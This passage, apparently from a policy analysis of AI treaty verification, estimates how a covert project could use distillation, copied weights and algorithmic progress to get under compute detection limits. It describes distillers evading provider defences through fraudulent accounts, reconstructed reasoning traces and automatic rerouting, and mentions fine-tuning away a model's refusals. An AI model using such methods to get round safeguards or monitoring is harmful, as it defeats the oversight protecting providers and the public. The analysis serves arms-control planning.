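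The acceleration was measured at companies with far more chips than B could hide, so a secret project working alone should expect less. But B could run the agents openly. If the agreement lets its scientists use the verified model, they can have it design experiments, write training code and analyse results while it runs in a declared data centre, where the work may look like ordinary programming. Only the experiments and the final training run would then need hidden chips.

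## Adding the effect of distillation from declared models

Besides helping with research, a declared model can generate training data for a secret project. A "student" model trained on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model can reach a given ability with less compute than one trained only on ordinary text. This is called distillation, and companies routinely use it to turn their large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. B could do the same, running the teacher in a declared data centre where inspectors expect the chips to be busy.

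### Answers, reasoning traces and probabilities

The simplest method needs only the teacher's finished answers. A developer sends questions to the teacher, throws out the bad answers and trains the student to reproduce the rest, using the ordinary training procedure and loss.

Reasoning models write out their work before they answer, including false starts and corrections. A student can learn from this reasoning trace as well as from the finished answer, which doesn't show how the teacher reached it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek generated 800,000 samples with its reasoning model R1 and fine-tuned six open models from Alibaba and Meta on them.

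The teacher's output probabilities carry more information than its text. At each step, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary (often 100,000 or more) and then picks one. The text records only the pick. A student that sees all the probabilities can learn from them with a different loss, which Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write for a single token as

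L = −τ² Σₐ p_T(a) log p_S(a)

- The sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary.
- p_T(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, and p_S(a) is the student's.
- Each model computes a raw score z_a for every token, and p(a) = exp(z_a/τ) / Σ_b exp(z_b/τ).
- τ is the temperature. A value above 1 evens out the probabilities, so that unlikely tokens count for more.

Suppose a training text reads "the patient has a high fever". In ordinary training, the student learns only that the last word was "fever". In distillation, the teacher might give 60 percent to "fever", 30 percent to "temperature" and 10 percent to "pulse", so the student also learns that "temperature" would have been reasonable. If the student gives these words 50, 20 and 30 percent, the distillation loss at τ = 1 is 1.02. Its minimum is 0.90, reached when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Developers can blend this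 loss with the ordinary one, but Busbridge and colleagues found that the distillation loss alone, at τ = 1, did about as well as the best blend.

### Querying a foreign model or owning the teacher

A rival limited to querying the teacher usually gets only text. The provider can withhold the probabilities, hide the reasoning trace, charge for every token and close the rival's account. The teacher may also refuse the questions the rival most wants answered.

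If the teacher is B's own declared model, B faces none of these obstacles. Its engineers can record probabilities and complete traces, and they can query the model as often as their declared chips allow. They could also train a small model alongside the large one, so that the student is trained on as much data as the teacher. Meta trained some of its Llama 4 models this way, and an outsider would find it very hard to do the same through a query service.

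Ownership also lets B do much of the computing in the open. With the usual approximations, the cost formula that Busbridge and colleagues use becomes

total compute ≈ 6 N_S D_S + 2 N_T D_S + 6 N_T D_T

where N_S and N_T are the parameters of student and teacher, D_S is the number of tokens the student trains on, and D_T the number the teacher trained on. The first term is the student's training, the second is the teacher's work in computing probabilities for the student's text, and the last is the teacher's own training.

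B has to hide only the compute used to train the student. If the student has 100 billion parameters, the teacher has a trillion, and the text is 10 trillion tokens long, training the student takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Computing the teacher's probabilities for that text takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which 100,000 declared H100-equivalents could supply in about six days at 40 percent of peak speed.

The data then has to reach the hidden site. Complete probabilities for 10 trillion tokens would fill about two million terabytes, so B would keep only those of the most likely tokens at each step. Keeping 50 per step would shrink the data to roughly 3,000 terabytes, or 150 large hard drives. Text takes up far less space. DeepSeek's 800,000 samples come to about 4 billion tokens, which fit on a phone. Inspectors who record the traffic leaving a declared cluster might notice a transfer of 3,000 terabytes, but they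 would have little chance of noticing the text.

### Starting from copied weights

If B can copy its teacher's outputs, it can often copy the teacher's weights too. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so at one byte each the model fits on a single drive. A copy of B's declared model matches the verified model on the first day without any training, and a little fine-tuning could remove its refusals. No limit on training runs would catch this, so A would have to rely on control over the weights or find the chips that run the copies.

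Distillation therefore helps B mainly when B can't copy a model or when a copy isn't enough. Inspectors might keep the declared weights in hardware that B can't open while letting B's staff use the model. The best teacher model might belong to A. Or B might want a smaller model that needs fewer hidden chips to run.

B can also use copied weights as a cheap starting point for a better model. DeepSeek made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3, a model it had already trained. The whole process took 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which comes to $294,000 at $2 an hour. DeepSeek's quoted cost for training V3 was $5.6 million, about nineteen times as much. On AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, V3 scored 39.2 percent and R1 scored 79.8 percent.

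DeepSeek's figures show why the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits further training of an existing model to 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of what it allows for new runs. An H800 is as fast as an H100 at the arithmetic used in training, so DeepSeek's 147,000 H800 hours at 40 percent of peak speed would be about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The true figure is probably lower, because much of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating text, which chips do less efficiently. Without that lower limit on further training, a state that already held the weights of a 10²⁶ FLOP model could add nearly 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning, at least five times what DeepSeek used, and still comply with the rule on new runs.

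The lower limit restricts reinforcement learning much more than distillation. Fine-tuning a student model with 32 billion parameters, making two or three passes over 4 billion tokens, takes about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, a fiftieth of the limit. Sixteen H100s could do it in about four days.

### How much compute a student saves

Among DeepSeek's students, ability falls as models get smaller. The table gives the average share of questions each model answered correctly in a single attempt on AIME, on MATH (500 problems from other mathematics competitions) and on GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science questions). The compute figure for R1 is Epoch AI's estimate. The figures for the students are 6 × parameters × tokens, assuming Alibaba trained every base model on 18 trillion tokens.

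| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA | Approximate training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 8 × 10²³ FLOP |
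| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 2 × 10²³ FLOP |

None of the students matches R1, and the largest took nearly as much compute as R1 once its base model is included. The saving shows up in a comparison with DeepSeek-V3, which took almost as much compute as R1 but didn't learn to reason at length. V3 scores 90.2 percent on MATH, and the 7-billion-parameter student beats it with about a fifth of the compute. On GPQA, V3 scores 59.1 percent, so the student needs 14 billion parameters to equal it, and the saving is less than threefold. (The students also write much longer answers than V3, which raises the cost of running them.)

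Anson Ho finds the same unevenness in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026). By his reading, distillation from R1 saved several times the pre-training compute for a given GPQA score and several orders of magnitude for a given MATH score. These differences suggest that a single benchmark is a poor guide to the savings. A note in the article describes the student models as trained on full probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on generated samples. The table therefore shows what a rival could achieve with text alone, if it could see the reasoning traces.

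Ho found only patchy evidence on broader abilities. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so sixfold is an upper bound on the savings from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models respond so quickly that they probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. Ho tentatively concludes that distillation can bring a developer close to a leading model's broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less.

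If the verified model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of five, B needs 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For a one-year run, B would then have to hide about 1,600 H100-equivalents instead of about 8,000. That is close to the size at which a site's cooling equipment looks ordinary from above.

Distillation takes little data. DeepSeek's 4 billion tokens are about 0.02 percent of the 18 trillion used to train the base models. Epoch AI puts another company's collection of Claude outputs at perhaps 100 billion tokens, still under 1 percent. The students get most of their knowledge from ordinary pre-training, which somebody has to run. If B can download a suitable base model, it can skip that step as well, but then the base model's quality limits the student.

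### Small students, narrow skills and reinforcement learning

Smaller students lose knowledge faster than technique. The 1.5-billion-parameter student keeps 86 percent of R1's score on MATH but only 47 percent of its score on GPQA. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25 percent, and this student does not score far above that. Its base model was a version that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, which inflates its MATH score. Ho would be surprised if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. OpenAI's mini models also often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts.

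A narrow project could accept these losses. If B wants a system for one branch of engineering, it can fill the training data with examples from that branch and ignore the teacher's other capabilities. Savings well beyond tenfold are plausible in this case. A system that advises a whole government, however, would need the breadth that small students lose.

Whether distillation can replace reinforcement learning depends on the task. DeepSeek compared the two on mathematics, code and science by giving Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter base model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. That model scored 47.0 percent on AIME, while a model of the same size distilled from R1 scored 72.6 percent. Distillation used less compute and worked better than having a small model discover a good method itself. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on even smaller models, of 7 and 16 billion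 parameters, produced no meaningful gain on AIME.

Skill at tasks with many steps is harder to copy. When an AI agent works through a long software project, the student's own mistakes lead it into situations that the teacher's records don't contain, so it has to practise recovering from them. Ho cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's view that reasoning across many kinds of environments typically takes large-scale reinforcement learning, and expects followers to need the equipment for it. But the teacher can reduce the work this practice requires by inventing tasks and grading the student's attempts. DeepSeek thought that reinforcement learning could substantially improve its students, and that surpassing human intelligence might still require more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

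### When ordinary training does better

In the largest controlled study of distillation, Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of web text. They wanted to know when distillation produces a better model than ordinary training with the same compute.

Whether distillation saves compute depends largely on whether the teacher already exists. If the developer has to train a teacher for just one student, it is always better to spend all the compute on the student. If the teacher already exists, distillation works better than ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute, which is higher for larger students. At that point ordinary training catches up, because a student with enough data can learn directly what the teacher would have taught it.

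A better teacher can also produce a worse student, an effect Busbridge and colleagues call the capacity gap. As the teacher improves, its probabilities become harder for a weak student to imitate, and eventually the student's performance declines. B might therefore get a better small model by distilling from one of its older or smaller declared models than from its best one.

B already has a teacher, so it meets the main condition. The crossover point for a secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP is uncertain, because the largest students in the study used far less compute. The study also measured how well models predict web text and did not test reasoning traces. Such traces are scarce in ordinary text, so ordinary training may take much longer to catch up with distillation on the skills they teach.

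### The accusations of 2026

Chinese developers' use of American models shows what a rival can do with queries alone, although the best-known figures come from Anthropic, one of the companies whose models they queried. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, the company accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from the American think tank SCSP. The last column of the table is only a rough guide because it assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Lambert suggested for MiniMax.

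| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Main targets | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks | 290 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | agentic coding, use of tools | 130 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | agentic reasoning, coding, computer use, vision | 34 billion |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers | 1.5 billion |

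SCSP calls these provider-reported allegations and notes that nobody has independently verified the counts. Anthropic competes with the four companies and supports restrictions on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in how the public sees these companies. But it describes specific evidence, such as account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The alleged campaigns vary widely in size. DeepSeek's alleged share is smaller than the dataset it made with its own R1, and probably couldn't by itself explain a leading model.

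The US government made a broader accusation in September. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six firms, adding StepFun and Z.AI. They alleged that the firms extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

The advisory's timeline is hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Either way, the list is weak evidence about how DeepSeek built the original R1.

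Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents and found that distillation in China had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and built 10,750 bilingual examples to train an Alibaba model. They also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a developer pays for an expensive answer once and can then train on it repeatedly.

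When US Commerce Department officials raised the practice in July, Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Alibaba did not answer Reuters's request for comment on its researchers' work. A US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

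These accounts show that large-scale distillation through queries is practical, but not how much compute it saved, because no outsider has trained the same models without the outputs of the American models.

### How well the defences work

Access restrictions have slowed distillation only partly, if at all. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but the companies it accused bought access through resellers who spread requests over many accounts. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated requests. When a provider closed one account, another replaced it.

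In February, Anthropic described several defences: classifiers that look for distillation patterns, stricter identity checks, and sharing warning signs with other companies. It gave no figures for how well they worked. The alleged Alibaba campaign came later, from 22 April to 5 June, and was larger than the three earlier campaigns combined. Anthropic did detect it, which is some evidence that the classifiers work, but after 28.8 million exchanges its operators already had most of the data they wanted.

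Hiding a model's reasoning removes the part of its output most useful for distillation. OpenAI showed o1's users only a summary of its reasoning, so the Shanghai researchers had its answers but not its original traces. There are ways around this. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek prompted Claude to take a finished response and write out the reasoning that could have led to it, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's traces. A reconstruction may differ from the original reasoning but would still be useful for training if it reliably led to correct answers. It is unknown how much of the original benefit a reconstruction preserves.

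The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend the subtler method of slightly altering answers when a provider suspects distillation, which makes the data less useful for training. But they also report that the companies doing the distilling use quality checks to detect such countermeasures, and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. Alterations large enough to spoil the training data could also harm legitimate customers whom the provider suspects by mistake.

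The most reliable defence is to withhold the best model from outside users or offer it only to selected customers, but this costs the company revenue. It also would not stop B from distilling its own declared model, which B's engineers can query internally. Every defence against foreign customers depends on the provider wanting to stop the distillation.

### What a lag in months contains

How closely followers trail the leaders doesn't by itself show how strong distillation is. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, but Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed, and some American companies publish weights.

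The gap between the best American and Chinese models has varied. On the same index, SCSP put it at approximately 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, and 9 in November 2025. A later comparison gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 a score of 158. The gap is forecast to widen. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, and named export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures.

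A lag of this kind has many causes. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States. The American contribution includes distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models for research. Release dates add noise to the measured lag, because a company can hold back its best model for months.

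A rough calculation shows how little can be inferred from the lag. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one. The equation used earlier gave a lag of about seventeen months for a hundredfold disadvantage with equal methods, so it gives about eight months for a ninefold one. The observed lag of open models is four months. Followers would make up the difference if they used their compute about three times as efficiently as the leaders, which is consistent with Ho's "several-fold" saving. But the shorter lag could be explained equally well by Chinese developers putting a larger share of their chips into one training run, tuning their models more closely to the benchmarks, or having good engineers. The benchmark data can't separate these explanations, as SCSP also acknowledges.

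tilmanr and Schaeffer think a better question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. A follower that mostly has its own methods would keep advancing and overtake them. One that depends on American outputs would slow down too, because its teachers would stop improving.

### Counting the saving once

Catch-up estimates come from models that developers released, some of which learned from other companies' outputs. The estimates therefore already include part of the saving from distillation, and an analyst who multiplies them by a further factor for distillation may count that part twice.

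Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with a speculative 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the Capabilities Index, against GPT-5's 150. Taken at face value, these figures mean that K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the training compute. But the American agencies list GPT-5 among the models Moonshot has distilled since mid-2025. If K2.5 benefited, the elevenfold difference already includes the compute saved by distillation, along with the effects of better methods and any waste in GPT-5's training.

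Suppose the compute needed for a capability fell a hundredfold over two years, and distillation accounts for a factor of four. All other improvements then account for a factor of 25, or 5× a year. Compounding that rate over the two years and applying the factor of four once gives the correct total of 100. Multiplying the hundredfold fall by another four would count distillation twice and give 400. If distillation began during those two years, it would also be wrong to treat the hundredfold fall as a permanent rate of 10× a year, because followers can't start using distillation a second time.

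An extra factor is justified when the starting rate excludes distillation, as the experiments with public training recipes and public data largely do. It is also justified to the extent that B could distil better than the commercial followers in the data, for example because it can see its own teacher's probabilities and complete traces. No one has published a measurement of that advantage.

The estimates also leave out the teacher's compute. The 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for K2.5 covers only Moonshot's own training. The agencies similarly call DeepSeek's quoted $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the true cost of the data DeepSeek obtained through distillation. If a student takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train and its teacher took 10²⁶, a developer without an existing teacher needs 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train both.

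Leaving out the teacher's compute makes training methods seem to have improved faster than they did. But the student's compute is the right number for A's inspectors, because the teacher is already declared and B has to hide only the student. If the agreement keeps B from using a strong teacher, B needs more compute again, and that number is too low.

### New declared models as new teachers

Against one fixed target, distillation lowers the requirement once. If the verified model took C operations, the compute B needs t years later is roughly

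C / (d × gᵗ)

where g is the yearly efficiency factor from everything except distillation, and d is the saving from distillation. Only g compounds. Once the student has learned what the teacher's answers have to offer, training it on more of the same answers adds little.

B can use the same saving again each time a better declared model appears. Suppose d is 5, the first verified model took 10²⁶ FLOP and its successor takes 10²⁷. Ignoring other progress, B needs 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the first and 2 × 10²⁶ to match the second. The factor of five applies to each target separately and doesn't grow to 25. The first model's outputs won't teach the second model's new skills, so B has to collect new outputs each time. Commercial followers do this quickly. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24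 hours.

A stronger successor might also reduce the compute needed to match the older model, by supplying more accurate answers or clearer explanations. This could make d somewhat larger with each declared release. The capacity gap could limit this increase, since small students may learn less from a much stronger teacher. Nobody has published an experiment that repeats distillation over several generations while holding the target fixed.

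If both states pause development of declared models, B will get no better teachers. It would then catch up more slowly than the measured rate, which comes from commercial followers that had new teachers every few months. If better teachers contributed a factor of two to a measured 10× a year, a pause would leave 5×. Distillation is unlikely to account for most of the measured rate, since studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found fast progress.

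A teacher whose weights are frozen can still produce better data if B runs it for longer on each question. R1 answers 79.8 percent of AIME questions correctly in a single attempt, but 86.7 percent when it generates many answers and the most common one is used. A student trained on those selected answers would learn from more accurate data than R1's single attempts provide. During a pause, B could therefore keep improving its training data on declared chips for as long as the agreement let it run the model freely.

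## Calculating when a detection limit stops working

To match a frozen verified model after t years, B needs C / (d × gᵗ) operations, where C is the model's training compute, g the yearly efficiency factor and d the saving from distillation that g doesn't already include. Let H be the largest undeclared training run, in FLOP, that would escape detection. The detection limit stops protecting A when B's requirement equals H, so gᵗ = C / (d × H). Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(g) gives

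years = ln(C / (d × H)) / ln(g)

The fraction C / (d × H) is the compute B needs at the start divided by the compute it can hide. If the fraction is below 1, the answer is negative, which means the limit has already failed.

### A worked case

Suppose the verified model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the largest run that escapes detection is 10²⁴ FLOP. Without distillation, B needs 500 times as much compute as it can hide. A fivefold saving from distillation reduces that to 100 times.

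| Efficiency factor per year | Origin of the rate | Years if d = 1 | Years if d = 5 | Time B gains from distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23× | model design and training methods only | 7.7 | 5.7 | 24 months |
| 3× | 2024 scaling-law study | 5.7 | 4.2 | 18 months |
| 10× | best guess in the February 2026 review | 2.7 | 2.0 | 8 months |
| 20× | Scher's overall guess | 2.1 | 1.5 | 6 months |
| 60× | top of the range that Barnett cites | 1.5 | 1.1 | 5 months |

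The date depends on the logarithm of g, so large disagreements about g produce smaller disagreements about how long the limit lasts. At a rate of 60×, the limit lasts about a quarter as long as at 3×, even though the rate is twenty times as high.

Distillation brings the date forward by ln(d) / ln(g) years, regardless of C and H. If it cuts the compute B needs fivefold, the date comes two years earlier when other progress is slow, but only a few months earlier when it is fast.

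A recurring saving against the same frozen model would make the limit fail much sooner than a one-time saving would. Suppose g is 3, and every year a new declared model serves as a better teacher and halves the compute requirement again. The requirement would then shrink by a factor of 6 each year, and the limit would fail after 3.5 years. With a single halving it would fail after 5.0 years, and with no halving after 5.7. No published experiment shows a saving that recurs in this way.

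The formula gives the date when B can start a run that A would miss. If H is what the hidden cluster can do in a year, B finishes the model a year later. B can also choose when to start. Waiting lets it use better methods but delays the run. If r is the number of operations the cluster performs in a year, a run that starts after s years takes C / (d × r × gˢ) years. B finishes earliest if the run lasts 1 / ln(g) years, about eleven months at 3× a year and five months at 10×. In the worked case without distillation, B would finish after about 6.7 years at 3× and 3.5 years at 10×.

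### Larger and changing hidden stocks

An H of 10²⁴ FLOP is hard to achieve. About 80 H100-equivalents can perform that much computation in a year, so A would have to find almost any hidden site with more than ten AI servers. The next table keeps the same verified model and varies the number of chips B can hide for a one-year run.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | 3× a year, d = 1 | 3× a year, d = 5 | 10× a year, d = 1 | 10× a year, d = 5 |
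|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5.7 years | 4.2 years | 2.7 years | 2.0 years |
| 1,000 | 3.4 years | 1.9 years | 1.6 years | 0.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.3 years | already failed | 0.6 years | already failed |
| 100,000 | already failed | already failed | already failed | already failed |

The public evidence can't rule out the two largest stocks in the table. On that evidence, a detection limit meant to protect a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would last little more than a year if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and it may have failed before the agreement began.

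H can also change over time. If it is multiplied by a factor h each year, the two rates combine:

years = ln(C / (d × H)) / ln(g × h)

In the 80-chip case at 3× a year, without distillation, the limit fails after 3.5 years instead of 5.7 if B smuggles in enough chips to double its hidden stock every year (h = 2). If a tenth of the chips break each year and B can't replace them, h is 0.9 and the limit lasts 6.3 years. If better monitoring each year halves the run that B can hide, the limit lasts about fifteen years. The limit never fails if g × h is 1 or less, which at 3× a year would require A to cut H by two-thirds every year.

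If all of B's chips suddenly stopped working after five years, as one critic of Plan A suggests, the 80-chip cluster would fail before algorithmic efficiency gains of 3× a year reduced the compute requirement enough for B to train the model. At 10× a year, B would have more than two years to train the model before the chips failed.

### Half a million hidden chips

The covert project in *AI 2040* has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, which can perform 6.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, more than twelve times the compute of the verified model in the worked case. If efficiency improves 3× a year, the formula gives −2.3 years, meaning the limit would have failed 2.3 years before the agreement. B could match the model in about a month of training, or in about six days if distillation cut the compute needed fivefold.

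A hidden cluster would take somewhat longer to match a larger verified model. If that model took ten million H100-equivalents a full year to train, or about 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the hidden cluster would start with a twentyfold compute shortfall. Efficiency gains would close that gap in 2.7 years at 3× a year, or in 1.3 years at 10× a year.

With a stock this large, only a declared frontier that keeps moving leaves a lasting gap. Let m be the yearly growth in the compute that the newest declared model would have needed with the first year's methods. The formula becomes

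years = ln(C / (d × H)) / ln(g × h / m)

If the declared projects use the same methods as B and also add chips, m is larger than g. In that case, a hidden stock that doesn't grow never catches up, however fast methods improve.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, roughly half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research and development, so the covert project would have a two-hundredth of that research compute. If everyone had equally good methods and split their chips between experiments and training in the same way, the equation used earlier for a hundredfold disadvantage would give the hidden model a lag of about twenty months at the frontier's recent pace. Distillation would help repeatedly here, because the covert project could learn from each new declared model. If this reduced the compute needed to match each one fivefold, the lag would fall to about fourteen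 months and stay there.

### Sampling the uncertain inputs

A single date hides how little anyone knows about g, d and H. A simulation can carry that uncertainty through to the answer:

1. Draw a value for each input from a distribution that reflects the evidence.
2. Calculate the number of years, counting a negative answer as a limit that has already failed.
3. Repeat this many thousands of times.
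4. Report the share of draws in which the limit has failed by each date.

This example fixes C at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and assumes that the logarithms of g, d and H each follow a bell curve. The median for g is 10×, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 50×, as in the February 2026 review. The median for d is 2.5, with an interval of 1.25 to 5. The median for H is 10²⁵ FLOP, with an interval of 10²⁴ to 10²⁶. These values for H assume better monitoring than the public evidence supports.

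| Years after the agreement | Chance that the limit has failed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6% |
| 1 | 38% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 3 | 82% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 10 | 94% |

The median time until the limit stops working is 1.3 years, and the 80 percent interval runs from about three months to nearly five years. The long upper tail comes from draws in which g is close to 1, and it raises the average, making the average a poor guide to when the agreement needs its first review. (In about 3 percent of draws g is below 1, which would mean that training methods get worse.) A negotiator who accepts at most a 10 percent chance of failure would have to review this limit within three months.

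The result is much worse with the public estimate of what B could hide. If the interval for H runs from 1.3 × 10²⁶ to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP (10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year), the limit has already failed in about three-quarters of the draws.

To see which input matters most, vary one at a time across its interval in the first simulation and hold the others at their medians:

| Input | Low value | High value | Change in the date |
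|---|---|---|---|
| g | 2×: 4.3 years | 50×: 0.8 years | 3.6 years |
| H | 10²⁴ FLOP: 2.3 years | 10²⁶ FLOP: 0.3 years | 2.0 years |
| d | 1.25: 1.6 years | 5: 1.0 years | 0.6 years |

The efficiency factor g moves the date most in this example. In general, a small percentage error in g shifts the date by t times as much as the same percentage error in H, where t is the number of years until the limit fails. Estimating g accurately therefore matters most when the date is many years away, while H matters more when it is less than a year away.

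This rule compares errors of the same size, but the real uncertainty about H can be larger than in the table. Epoch AI's range for the chips smuggled into China covers a factor of 5.5. That much uncertainty in the hidden stock shifts the date when the limit stops working by about nineteen months if efficiency grows 3× a year, and by about nine months at 10×. Where the hidden stock falls in the full range of 80 to 500,000 chips determines whether the limit ever protected A.

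A can also recover more easily from an error in H than from one in g. Barnett classifies continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and losing track of existing chips as only difficult. If A later finds a hidden site, H falls and the limit may work again, but inspectors cannot take back a better training method once researchers everywhere know it.

The simulation draws the three inputs independently, although they are connected. When a high g comes from commercial followers, d should usually be lower, because the measured rate already includes some distillation. Draws where both are high therefore make the limit appear to fail too early. A small H should go with a lower g, because some efficiency gains shrink in small training runs. Ignoring this also makes the limit appear to fail too early when H is small.

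### Where extrapolation fails

The formula assumes that g stays constant while the requirement falls from C to H. In the worked case, the requirement falls 500-fold, which takes B from a very large run to a much smaller one, where some gains may no longer help. To allow for this, an analyst can divide the fall into stages and add up the time each one takes. If methods improve 10× a year until the requirement reaches 10²⁵ FLOP and only 3× a year after that, the first stage takes 1.7 years and the second 2.1, for a total of 3.8 years instead of the 2.7 at a constant 10×. If the rates are 3× and 1.5×, the total is 9.2 years instead of the 5.7 at a constant 3×.

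Progress may also slow because declared companies stop the large experiments that test new methods. If efficiency improved 10× in the first year and 2× each year afterwards, the 500-fold fall would take 6.6 years. But nobody has observed the field under such a restriction, and a pause in large training runs wouldn't automatically stop research on small ones. Barnett argues that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

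Every capability must require some minimum amount of compute, since no method can train a model with zero operations. At 10× a year, the requirement in the worked case would fall to 5 × 10¹² FLOP after fourteen years. An H100 performs that many operations in about a hundredth of a second, so the trend has to end well before then. If the minimum is above H, the detection limit never fails. If it is half of H, the limit in the worked case lasts 3.0 years at 10× a year instead of 2.7. A minimum therefore adds little time unless it is very close to H or above it.

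No one knows the minimum, but a rough comparison with people suggests that it could be low. If a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is a common but very uncertain guess, 25 years of learning takes about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly less than the H of 10²⁴ in the worked case. The comparison leaves out what evolution built into the brain, so it doesn't show that a computer could learn as much with so few operations.

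Automated research would make the limit fail sooner. If AI agents make methods improve *a* times as fast, the yearly factor rises from *g* to *g*ᵃ, and the time until the limit fails is divided by *a*. With the 1.7-fold speed-up that forecasters inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic, 5.7 years becomes 3.3.

The speed-up may keep growing. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports on an expert workshop that the Georgetown University research centre held in July 2025. Some observers expected fully automated AI research and a rapid acceleration in capabilities, while others saw AI's use in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. METR's assessment came more than a year later and weakens the second view, at least for companies with plenty of chips. No one yet knows how large the speed-up would be for a hidden project, or for a field whose large training runs had stopped.

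A constant g also doesn't account for a sudden breakthrough, which would act like d and remove part of the shortfall at once. In the worked case, a method that cut the compute needed by a factor of 500 and worked in small training runs would end the protection on the day B learned of it.

### Why "two years" and "more than a decade" can both be right

Astral Codex Ten reports that the forecasters behind Plan A expect a covert project to need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors. The worked case gives about two years at 20×, but the two figures concern different targets. In the worked case, B tries to match an existing frozen model, and the methods behind it are known. In Plan A, the covert project has to reach a capability that no one has when the deal begins, with far less research compute than the declared companies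 had.

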